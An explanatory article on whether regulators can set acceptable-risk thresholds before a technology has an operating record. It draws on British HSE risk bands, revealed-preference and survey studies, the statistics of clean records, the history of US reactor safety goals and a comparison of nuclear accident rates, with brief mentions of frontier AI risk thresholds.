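# Can regulators set acceptable levels of risk for a technology before there is experience of using it?

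## What it means to fix an acceptable risk in advance

An acceptable-risk threshold is a stated level of risk, in numbers or words, above which people may not use a technology or must make it safer. Regulators have set such thresholds for nuclear reactors, aircraft, drugs, food additives and genetic engineering. More recently, governments and companies have begun to set them for driverless cars and for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They have often had to set thresholds in advance, before there was enough operating experience (reactor-years, flight hours, patients treated, miles driven) to measure the technology's risk directly. The alternative is to allow use first and set the threshold later, which exposes early users and people living nearby to a risk that nobody has measured.

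The Thames Barrier, the row of movable gates that protects central London from tidal floods, is a simple example. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of industrial risk, gives the barrier's specification: the chance of a freak tide overtopping it had to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. A barrier that exactly met this limit would have a 97% chance of getting through its first thirty years without being overtopped, but if the true risk were 1 in 100 a year, the chance would still be about 74%. Thirty years without a failure would therefore do little to show whether the barrier met the limit, so the assurance had to come from calculation.

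### Choosing, estimating and verifying

A requirement like "less than 1 in 1,000 a year" involves three tasks that people often treat as one. The first is to choose the level, which is a value judgement about, for example, how much flood risk Londoners should bear for the sake of a cheaper barrier. The second is to estimate the risk of the actual design. The third is to show that the estimate is right, or at least not badly wrong.

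*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence in standard risk management. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, estimates likelihood and consequences later, and only then compares the estimates with the criteria. The sequence has no separate stage for verifying the estimates, so any verification would fall under general activities such as monitoring and review.

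Estimating a risk and judging whether it is tolerable call for different people and different evidence. HSE held that final judgements on tolerability are "not matters for experts alone", since other people have to bear the risk. Estimation is expert work, but HSE's own document shows that an estimate can fall far short of a demonstration. In 1988 HSE calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a nuclear plant at about 1 in a million a year. Because the calculation left out some factors, above all human error, HSE put the real figure somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The methods had improved by the 1992 revision, but HSE still had to argue that good design would keep the remaining unquantified factors from raising the chance of a large release by as much as ten times. That was a judgement about design and management, and HSE conceded that operators' errors of misunderstanding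 were too rare for past experience to give a reliable estimate for a particular plant.

Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat the choice of level for AI as a set of trade-offs: harm against benefit, safety against the cost of safety measures, and what to do about uncertainty in all of these. A society could settle all of these trade-offs and still be unable to apply the level it chose, because, as they also say, estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. What engineers can build and calculate can also influence how much risk the public is expected to tolerate. When HSE adopted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the risk to any member of the public from a new nuclear station, it did so partly because the figure was "broadly achievable and measurable".

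### Ways of stating a level

Regulators state levels in a handful of ways:

- As an absolute frequency. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.
- As a comparison with a risk people already accept, or comparative standard. A driverless car must be at least as safe as a human driver.
- As a ban on any risk. US food law forbids additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose.
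- As a balance of benefit and cost. A drug regulator approves a medicine if its benefits to patients outweigh its harms.
- As a set of bands, with a different duty in each. This is the British scheme for industrial risk.

Each wording makes some of the later work easier and some harder. With a comparison, the regulator doesn't have to name a number, but needs good data on the thing compared and must decide which human driver is meant. Even a ban can end up needing a number. An article on Econlib, an economics website, traces the "one in a million" standard to the US Food and Drug Administration's efforts to find a figure essentially equal to zero. Balancing requires measuring costs and benefits in the same unit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the general statement of HSE's approach, explains that for cost-benefit work in 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million,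 and used higher values for risks to which people seem especially averse.

The unit of time matters as much as the number. A one-in-a-million risk of death per year adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over a seventy-year life. The same risk per hour adds up to nearly 1 in 100 per year, which is about the average risk of dying from all causes.

The banded scheme combines several of the other forms, and later regulators have borrowed from it. HSE began from three tests that it thought people already apply in daily life. A risk may be so great that people refuse it outright, or so small that no further precaution is necessary. If it falls between the two, they should reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a phrase from British safety practice. This obliges whoever creates the risk to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is out of proportion to the safety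 it adds. HSE called the middle band "tolerable", which it distinguished from "acceptable". Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and continuing to reduce it, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is.

| Band | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | Ruled out whatever the benefit, save for exceptional reasons |
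| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Allowed if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | Usually no further action |

HSE explained where the figures came from. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk that any large group of British workers except fishermen ordinarily faced, though small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers also faced more. HSE reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, and noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave. HSE first published these figures for nuclear power and by 2001 was applying the scheme, as guidelines, to industrial risk in general.

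The upper limits decide few cases, and HSE itself wrote that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about one-twentieth of the limit for workers. Most decisions fall in the middle band, where HSE relies heavily on established good practice to judge what is reasonably practicable. That is sensible for an industry with decades of practice, but a new technology may have no established practice, and then the middle band gives much less guidance.

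### Where the levels come from

HSE took its numbers from risks that Britons were already running. A well-known earlier version of this idea appears in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), where the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that societies had historically reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst could infer the acceptable level of risk from accident statistics and apply it to decisions about new technology. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences, because it infers what people want from what they do.

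Starr explicitly assumed that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to support predictions. He then plotted the risk of death in various activities against an estimate of their benefit in money, and drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of sport, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as those of electric power. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk. People also seemed to use the risk of death from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

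These results circulated widely, often without Starr's own caveats, and Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. Part of the evidence for the third-power rule was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work, and only a little for the danger. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the relation between pay and risk was close to a straight line. The curve for involuntary activities rested on four points. One of them, natural hazards, had no estimated benefit, so its place on the benefit axis was arbitrary, and removing it changed the third power to a sixth. For voluntary activities the best fit was a power of 1.8. The two new curves crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk could not be constant, at 1,000 or any other value. Individual points also depended on how benefits were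 estimated. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another equally reasonable method gave about $100.

Starr's figures are therefore unreliable. His finding that people accept greater risks when they are voluntary is more plausible, and Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control plays an important part in what people accept. HSE's scheme also allows workers, who at least partly choose their jobs, to face ten times the risk of the public, though this is a far smaller difference than Starr's ratio would have suggested.

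A more basic objection is that accident records show the risks people ran, but not what they believed about those risks or whether they had any say in them. For their 1978 paper "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues therefore asked people directly. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, and some members' husbands. One group rated the risks of thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power, and another group rated the benefits. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they scored each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and how well scientists understand it.

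About half of the judgements were that the activity should be safer, some 40% that its present risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that society wants the level of risk it has reached. The participants also saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how much good it did. A modest connection appeared only after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level the participants called acceptable. Two qualities accounted for much of the variation in people's attitudes. One was dread, which covers risks that feel catastrophic and fatal. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. A technology without a record will usually score high on unfamiliarity, so people may want a stricter limit for it than for an old technology with the same estimated death rate.

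Asking people what risks they accept has its own weaknesses. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans, changing the wording as little as possible. The ranking of the thirty items by risk was much the same as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83, but the judgements of acceptability had changed. Only 26% of judgements were now that an activity should be safer, and 66% were that its risk was acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that many of the activities had become safer, though their sample was also more varied. The link between acceptable risk and benefit disappeared. Handguns ranked as the riskiest item, yet respondents on average judged their risk to be about right, while they thought cars should be several times safer.

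People's views of what is dangerous thus look fairly stable, but their views of how much danger a given benefit justifies do not. Both methods also depend on familiarity, since Starr used activities with decades of statistics and the participants in 1978 and 2013 judged things they had lived alongside for years. When a risk level is set before a technology is in use, either method can supply a reference point (cars, coal, mining), but someone still has to argue that the new technology resembles the old one in the respects people care about. HSE said that societies should settle such questions by public discussion and through their representative institutions and legal processes. That gives the choice legitimacy but does not reduce the uncertainty in the risk estimate.

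### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose a regulator has settled on a level and a developer wants to show by trial that a technology meets it. A short calculation gives the amount of testing required. Let p be the probability that a single use causes the harm, and let the uses be independent of one another. The probability that n uses all pass without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that probability to 5%:

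(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 divided by n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case of harm more than 95% of the time.

If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none die from it, the upper bound on the risk of death is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then took the drug, the trial result would be compatible with up to 10,000 deaths. For 300 million miles of driving without a death, the bound is 1 death in 100 million miles. That is roughly the current death rate on American roads, so even a test this large would show little more than that a driverless car was about as safe as the cars it replaced. To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion flight hours,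 the developer would need three billion flight hours without a failure. To show that a risk meets HSE's figure of one in a million a year would take three million person-years of exposure without a death.

A technology whose risk is exactly at the limit would on average cause three cases of harm during such a test, and would pass only one time in twenty. To have a nine in ten chance of passing, it would need to be almost thirty times safer than the limit. A single case of harm raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that every trial is alike, so the earlier count may not apply to a new version of the product or a new kind of user. Nor does the test detect slow harms. HSE noted that the extra risk of death for radiation workers is essentially zero for the first ten to twenty years and peaks ten to twenty years after the exposure ends, so a plant could have a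 serious problem and still record no harm in its first decade.

HSE's procedures reflect the same caution. Its assessors do not assume that a risk is absent because there is no evidence of it, although they accept that a persistent lack of evidence after a thorough search may be informative. The rule of three estimates how high the risk could still be when no harm has been observed.

For very small risks, the only trial large enough to verify the level is wide use. Regulators can work around this in several ways. They can use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the frequency of an accident from the failure rates of a system's parts and is the basis of the safety goals for American reactors. They can check a surrogate measure that is easier to observe than the harm, as HSE does when it limits the concentration of a chemical in workplace air because it cannot observe the illness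 directly. Or they can use staged deployment, widening use step by step and making each step conditional on evidence from the one before. Each method assumes something that the trial would have tested. The first assumes that the parts fail independently, the second that the surrogate tracks the harm, and the third that the next ten thousand users resemble the last thousand.

### Questions to put to each case

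The same five questions apply to reactors, aircraft, drugs, food additives, recombinant DNA research, automated driving and frontier AI, although they differ in almost every technical respect.

1. What did people know about the risk when they set the level?
2. How did they derive the level?
3. Could anyone check compliance beforehand?
4. What did experience then show?
5. What did the regulator change as a result?

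Experience can reveal several kinds of fault in a threshold. It may be too lax and permit harm that people refuse to accept once they see it. It may be too strict, which is easy to miss because nobody counts the benefits it prevented. HSE warned that limits based on unrealistic worst cases can lead to safety at disproportionate cost. A threshold may also be impossible to check, so that outsiders cannot confirm whether a developer has met it.

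A limit set in advance may also be aimed at the wrong harm. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from domestic gas in Great Britain, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, which was within HSE's "broadly acceptable" band. But that average included millions of households with well-kept boilers. Some of the deaths that caused most concern occurred in rented homes, often let to young people, where landlords had avoided the cost of a simple safety check. HSE enforced the law firmly against such landlords, although the average risk was already low enough under its own numerical guideline to require no further action.

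## How the United States set its reactor safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States, required regulators to provide "adequate protection" to the public. Congress left the phrase for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to define, which then ran both the weapons programme and civilian nuclear power. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, and it did not make them binding.

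### Licensing by judgement

In the 1950s nobody could have calculated the risk from a reactor. Among other things, engineers did not yet know how radiation changes the materials in a reactor, how long steel lasts under stress there, or how water reacts with uranium (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). The Atomic Energy Commission had little evidence beyond the safety record of its own experimental reactors. It therefore judged each application separately, and granted a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. It could leave open safety questions until it considered the operating licence. In 1956 the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who reviewed applications, told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent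 judgment".

The law required the AEC to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, so the agency was not neutral. One of its commissioners worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Soon afterwards the AEC gave a group of utilities a permit for an experimental type of reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, despite the advisory committee's reservations.

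Without probabilities, the AEC relied on conservative design rules. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the advisory committee in 2025, engineers imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and used the results as an upper bound on what a real accident could do. Regulators also insisted on defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection, such as a strong containment building and a site away from cities, in case the first ones failed. Inspectors could check a plant against these rules, but nobody worked out how much risk the public still faced from a plant that met them all.

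### Numbers without a method

Engineers proposed the first numerical limits well before anyone could show that an American reactor met one. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging a reactor by how often accidents would be expected and how much radioactive iodine each would release. For each size of release, he proposed a maximum frequency. On a graph these limits form a line that slopes downward, because larger releases must be rarer. A design is acceptable if all its possible accidents fall below the line.

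In 1973 the AEC's regulatory staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They defined a serious accident as one that caused a radiation dose above the limits in the AEC's rules for choosing reactor sites, which were 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. Three years later the advisory committee offered Congress the same figure as an interim criterion, but it defined a serious accident as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The committee's version was more lenient, because experts generally agreed that exceeding the dose limits would not necessarily do that much harm.

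Operating experience could not demonstrate so low a rate, since even a hundred reactors would need 30,000 years without a serious accident.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The alternative was to calculate the risk. In October 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study.

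An assessment of this kind starts with a list of events that could upset a plant, such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid, and an estimated frequency for each. For each event, the analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails, so that each path is one possible accident. They estimate the probability that a safeguard fails with a fault tree, which breaks the safeguard down into pumps, valves, switches and human actions that have some record of failure. Multiplying the frequency of the initial event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that accident. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in severely damaged fuel gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

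Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses grid power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. Suppose also that when both fail, the operators restore power too late in one case out of ten. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage by this route is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in a million per year.

Now suppose that a shared problem, such as a flood or bad fuel, disables both generators one time in every 1,000 that the plant needs them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it raises the frequency to about 11 in a million. An analyst who overlooks it gets an answer about eleven times too low, even though every figure for the individual parts is right.

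Two more stages of analysis link damaged fuel to deaths. Analysts first estimate whether the containment building holds and how much radioactive material escapes. They then trace the material through the air and, according to a later NRC guide to the method, calculate the doses people receive, the effect of emergency measures, and the resulting illness. Data are scarcest in these stages. In a worked example for the Surry plant in Virginia, NRC formally surveyed experts' opinions to estimate both the pressure at which the containment would fail and the share of radioactive products that would escape from the core.

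The *Reactor Safety Study* examined two plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors to that from meteorites. Critics attacked the figures and the comparison, and NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and deserved wider use, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 NRC accepted these findings and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

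The NRC had a method for comparing a reactor's risk with a numerical limit, but it no longer trusted the only overall risk estimate the method had produced. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted.

### The 1980 trial goals

In May 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consider quantitative safety goals. The committee admitted that engineering judgement would often remain the main basis for decisions, but thought numbers could serve as yardsticks for that judgement. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident also told NRC to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. NRC's action plan after the accident included an item, Task V.A, to develop a general approach to acceptable risk and to trading safety against cost.

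The advisory committee produced a first set of trial goals in October 1980. Each rule on risk set an upper limit, above which a plant was not acceptable, and a lower goal to aim for, similar to the British bands. The goal for a large-scale fuel melt was less than one in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the true frequency was much lower than this, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures were so hard to analyse. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release, so that there would be a second barrier if melts were more frequent than analysts estimated.

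The committee set its limits on deaths among the general public by comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large plant generates in a year. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it set an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths, equal to the low end of the estimate for coal, and a goal of fewer than two. The limits for early deaths, those that follow soon after an accident, were five times stricter.

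The committee also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once counted as nearly 4,000 deaths. Plants that met the other rules would still have to make improvements if these cost no more than $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted or $5 million for each early death averted, with early deaths weighted as above.

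Industry groups had their own proposals, which varied widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, would have allowed the most exposed neighbour of a plant a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr, who had tried in a 1969 paper to infer acceptable risk from accident statistics and was by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, about equal to the ordinary risks of daily life. He also argued that owners would often demand more safety than the public did, because they wanted to protect an expensive plant. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered a choice of two limits, 100 or 0.1 eventual cancer deaths, for accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. The limits differed by a factor of 1,000 solely because of how much weight society might wish to give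 to nuclear accidents, which no risk assessment could settle.

### What survived to 1986

In February 1982 NRC published its own proposal, which stated two goals in words and supported both with numerical guidelines. The first goal was that nuclear accidents should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second was that the risk to society should be as low as reasonably achievable, and comparable to or below that of generating electricity by competing methods. After public comment, NRC issued a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial, and a final policy statement in August 1986.

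| Element | 1980 trial goals | 1982 proposal | 1983 trial version | 1986 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | Paired limits and goals | 0.1% of background risk | 0.1% of background risk | 0.1% of background risk |
| Area for the cancer guideline | Most exposed individuals | Within 50 miles | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Comparison with other power sources | A number based on coal | In words | In words | In words |
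| Core melt | Goal of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000, subordinate to the health objectives | No number |
| Extra weight for large accidents | Yes | No | No | No |
| Price of safety | $1 million or $5 million per death averted | $1,000 per person-rem | $1,000 per person-rem, mainly for plants that missed an objective | No number |

A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person. The trade association had equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved. At that rate, the NRC's figure of $1,000 per person-rem came to $10 million per life saved.

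The two-year trial was a fairly weak test. NRC staff took a few past regulatory decisions and asked whether the goals would have led to the same results. They generally would have, but the answer depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. The trial showed that the goals fitted existing practice, but could not show whether that practice was safe enough.

NRC dropped several elements of its safety goals between 1982 and 1986. In 1983 it removed the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from the second goal and said that plants that met all the objectives needed no further cost-benefit analysis. The advisory committee feared that such analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions rather than one of several, and the final statement left out the price. It also left out the number for core melts, although the committee had asked for more emphasis on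 it. Instead, the commissioners wrote that they aimed to give reasonable assurance that no American plant would suffer severe core damage. They gave public confidence as one reason, since a damaged core could harm the industry even if nobody outside the plant was hurt.

Moving the cancer guideline from 50 miles to 10 focused it on the people who would receive most of the dose. But as the advisory committee pointed out, the guideline concerned individual risk and took no account of how many people were affected. A plant near a city and a plant in a desert could satisfy it equally well. NRC kept its goal for society as a whole, but only as a qualitative statement.

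NRC's final numbers covered only deaths and included no objective for contaminated land. The committee had considered the loss of farmland and water supplies in 1980 but found no sound basis for a limit. NRC's staff revisited the question in 2000 and advised against a numerical goal, partly because the tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were weak. In 2013, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the commissioners chose to improve their guidance on economic losses rather than pursue a separate policy on property damage.

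### From background risk to core damage

The two surviving numerical objectives compare the risk from a plant with the risks its neighbours already face. The first is that the average person living within a mile of the plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The second is that people within ten miles should face a risk of fatal cancer from the plant no greater than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

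Industry guidance from 2019, which NRC endorsed for new types of reactor, converts these percentages into yearly limits of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. Dividing by 0.1% gives the background rates behind them:

- Accidental death: about 1 in 2,000 per year. One-thousandth of that is 1 in 2 million.
- Death from cancer: about 1 in 500 per year. One-thousandth of that is 1 in 500,000.

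Both limits are close to the risk of one in a million a year that British regulators treat as broadly acceptable. NRC chose 0.1% because it judged that a share that small would give people near a plant no special reason for concern. It did not present the percentage as the point at which harm begins, and it added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

Engineers cannot easily design a part such as a valve to meet a target for cancer rates. To test a plant directly against these objectives, an analyst has to work through every stage of the calculation, including the weather and the evacuation, which are the least certain. The NRC therefore looked for a surrogate measure that depended only on the plant.

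The first candidate was a large release of radioactive material, which the 1986 statement suggested should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The statement did not define "large". The NRC's staff spent several years trying to define it and gave up in 1993, after finding that at a frequency of one in a million, any definition would be stricter than the health objectives by several powers of ten. The one-in-a-million figure had been used since 1973 for three different events, and nobody had derived it from the health objectives.

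In 1997 the staff settled on a different measure, the frequency of a large early release. This is a release that escapes before people nearby can evacuate effectively and could therefore cause early deaths. From existing risk assessments they estimated that a limit of one per 100,000 reactor-years would be enough to meet the first objective. The implied arithmetic is

1 in 100,000 × chance of death given a release ≤ 1 in 2 million,

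so the surrogate works if the average person within a mile has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of dying when such a release happens.

The frequency of core damage serves as a surrogate for the risk of fatal cancer. If core damage accidents happen once per 10,000 reactor-years, the second objective is met as long as the average person within ten miles has no more than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer from the accident. The 1 in 10,000 figure came from a 1980 proposal by the advisory committee, and was not derived from the health objectives either. The trade association supported the same figure that year, arguing that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades across the whole industry. The commissioners left the figure out of their 1986 policy, but in 1990 they called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". They also accepted that in new designs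 the containment should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the figure the staff later adopted for large early releases.

The numbers are consistent mostly because people adjusted them to one another over seventeen years. How well the surrogates represent the objectives also depends on local conditions. If an evacuation fails or the wind carries the plume over a town, the chance of death given a release could be higher than the calculation assumes, so a plant could meet the surrogate but miss the objective.

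### Why the goals never became requirements

NRC did not require plants to meet the goals. In a later proposal to revise the policy statement, NRC staff wrote that it "was not a regulation", though it influenced other decisions, such as whether to order improvements at existing plants.

Adequate protection is a legal finding about a particular plant on a particular site, and NRC presumes that a plant provides it if the plant complies with the regulations. The advisory committee proposed using the safety goals more generally, to judge NRC's body of regulations by whether the plants built under them, taken together, met the goals. If they did not, NRC would need to change the regulations rather than one plant's licence.

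The other reason was uncertainty. In 1986 the commissioners decided to compare the goals with mean estimates of risk, but warned that it was still necessary to understand the basis for those estimates. Some of the largest uncertainties, such as how a core melts and how a containment building responds, existed because there was little experience of severe accidents. The advisory committee complained that year that it could find no proper guidance on how to use such uncertain information in a decision. In 1987 it wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict" risk. It also wanted an objective for how well a plant was run, since the calculations mostly covered its design, but nobody had worked out how to express one. In 1990 the commissioners reviewed a sample of risk assessments in which the plants did better than the health objectives required, but concluded that the results were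 too uncertain for the objectives to become licensing standards.

From 2020, the NRC's staff drafted rules for advanced reactors that would, for the first time, have required applicants to demonstrate that they met the health objectives (White, 2024, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*). White's organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, objected that this would in practice force every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where another method could show that the design was safe. The commissioners rejected the requirement and told the staff to revise it. New rules followed in 2026.

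### How far NRC set the level in advance

By 1986 American utilities had been running commercial reactors for almost thirty years, and one reactor had suffered a serious accident. Unlike Farmer's line and the AEC staff's figure, the formal goals were therefore set after experience with the technology. NRC could look at existing plants and choose goals that most of them seemed to meet. The advisory committee acknowledged this when it recommended the core damage figure "for all but a few existing plants".

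But even thirty years of operation was too little to verify the numbers. Confirming a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year from experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 300 years for a hundred reactors. NRC learned a good deal from experience about how pumps and valves fail, which improved the calculations, but very little about the rare combinations of failures that damage a core.

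New reactor designs had no operating record, so NRC was setting an acceptable level of risk for them in advance. Utilities and the manufacturer General Electric had volunteered to aim for one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years in their next generation of plants, compared with the existing benchmark of one per 10,000. In 1990 the commissioners praised the industry's target but declined to adopt it, and kept the existing benchmark for both old and new water-cooled reactors.

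## How the reactor numbers compare with the accident record

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, which is too few to confirm the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Refuting a claimed frequency can take far less experience. If a manufacturer calculates that its reactor will suffer core damage once in a million years, a few such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would cast doubt on the figure, provided the reactors are alike.

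### A test against eight accidents

Suvrat Raju, an Indian physicist, ran a test of this kind in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). Raju was responding to claims about reactors in India, some of them still being planned. The French company Areva had calculated a core damage frequency of 7.1 in ten million per reactor-year for its EPR design, and Westinghouse had calculated 5.1 in ten million for its AP1000. Officials at India's state nuclear company gave 1 in ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam, but Raju could not find the calculation behind that figure.

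For the accident record, he counted only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. This excluded experimental plants and left eight:

- Saint-Laurent A-1 (1969) and A-2 (1980) in France
- Three Mile Island 2 (1979) in the United States
- Chernobyl 4 (1986) in the Soviet Union
- Greifswald 5 (1989) in East Germany
- Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 (2011) in Japan

Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 1 in 1,906, or 5.2 in 10,000.

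Eight accidents could in principle be bad luck, so Raju also worked out how confidently he could reject a lower rate. He assumed that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate λ per reactor-year. The number of accidents in T reactor-years then follows the Poisson distribution, a common model for rare events:

P(n accidents) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

This gives the probability of eight accidents at a known rate. Raju wanted the reverse, the probability of a rate given eight accidents, and used Bayes' theorem to get it. He started by treating all rates as equally plausible, then weighted each one by the probability it gave to the actual number of accidents. The probability that the true rate is no higher than a claimed value λ₀ is the share of the total weight at or below λ₀. When λ₀T is small, this is about

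(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λ₀T is 0.0108. This means that if every reactor in the world had matched Areva's accident rate for the EPR, the expected number of accidents by 2012 would have been about 0.01. There were eight, and given that record, the probability that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

The assumption of independence does not hold for Fukushima, where a single tsunami led to three meltdowns. Raju argued that all three should be counted, since each reactor contributes its years of operation to the total. That is correct for the average rate, but three meltdowns with one cause are weaker evidence than three separate ones. He therefore repeated the calculation with Fukushima as a single accident. The observed rate fell to 3.9 in 10,000 and the probability for the EPR rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but these changes make no practical difference.

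Raju also tried a version of the model in which reactors become safer, with the accident rate falling exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability that Areva's figure was right was then about 1 in 100 billion, again counting Fukushima as one accident. But Raju had assumed beforehand that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early commercial reactors. If a new design were a thousand times safer than those, the model could hardly show it. The test is therefore strong evidence about the reactors that existed up to 2012, but much weaker evidence about a new design that had barely begun to operate.

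Raju also inferred from foreign suppliers' response to liability that they did not trust their own accident figures. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees and let the operator recover some of it from a supplier of substandard equipment. If accidents happened once in ten million reactor-years, insuring the whole sum should have cost about 2,500 rupees a year per reactor. Foreign suppliers nevertheless refused to sign contracts on these terms. Their refusal is suggestive, but companies often refuse even a remote liability if it is large and they doubt that a legal cap will hold.

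### A fivefold gap and a thousandfold gap

The accident record is much closer to the American benchmark than to the manufacturers' figures. The table gives all the rates in the same unit. The figures for American plants come from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

| Rate | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
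|---|---|
| World record, eight accidents | 520 |
| World record, Fukushima as one accident | 390 |
| American record, one accident | 260 |
| NRC's benchmark | 100 |
| Average calculated for American plants in operation | 50 |
| Calculated for the EPR | 0.7 |
| Calculated for the AP1000 | 0.5 |
| Stated for Kudankulam | 0.1 |

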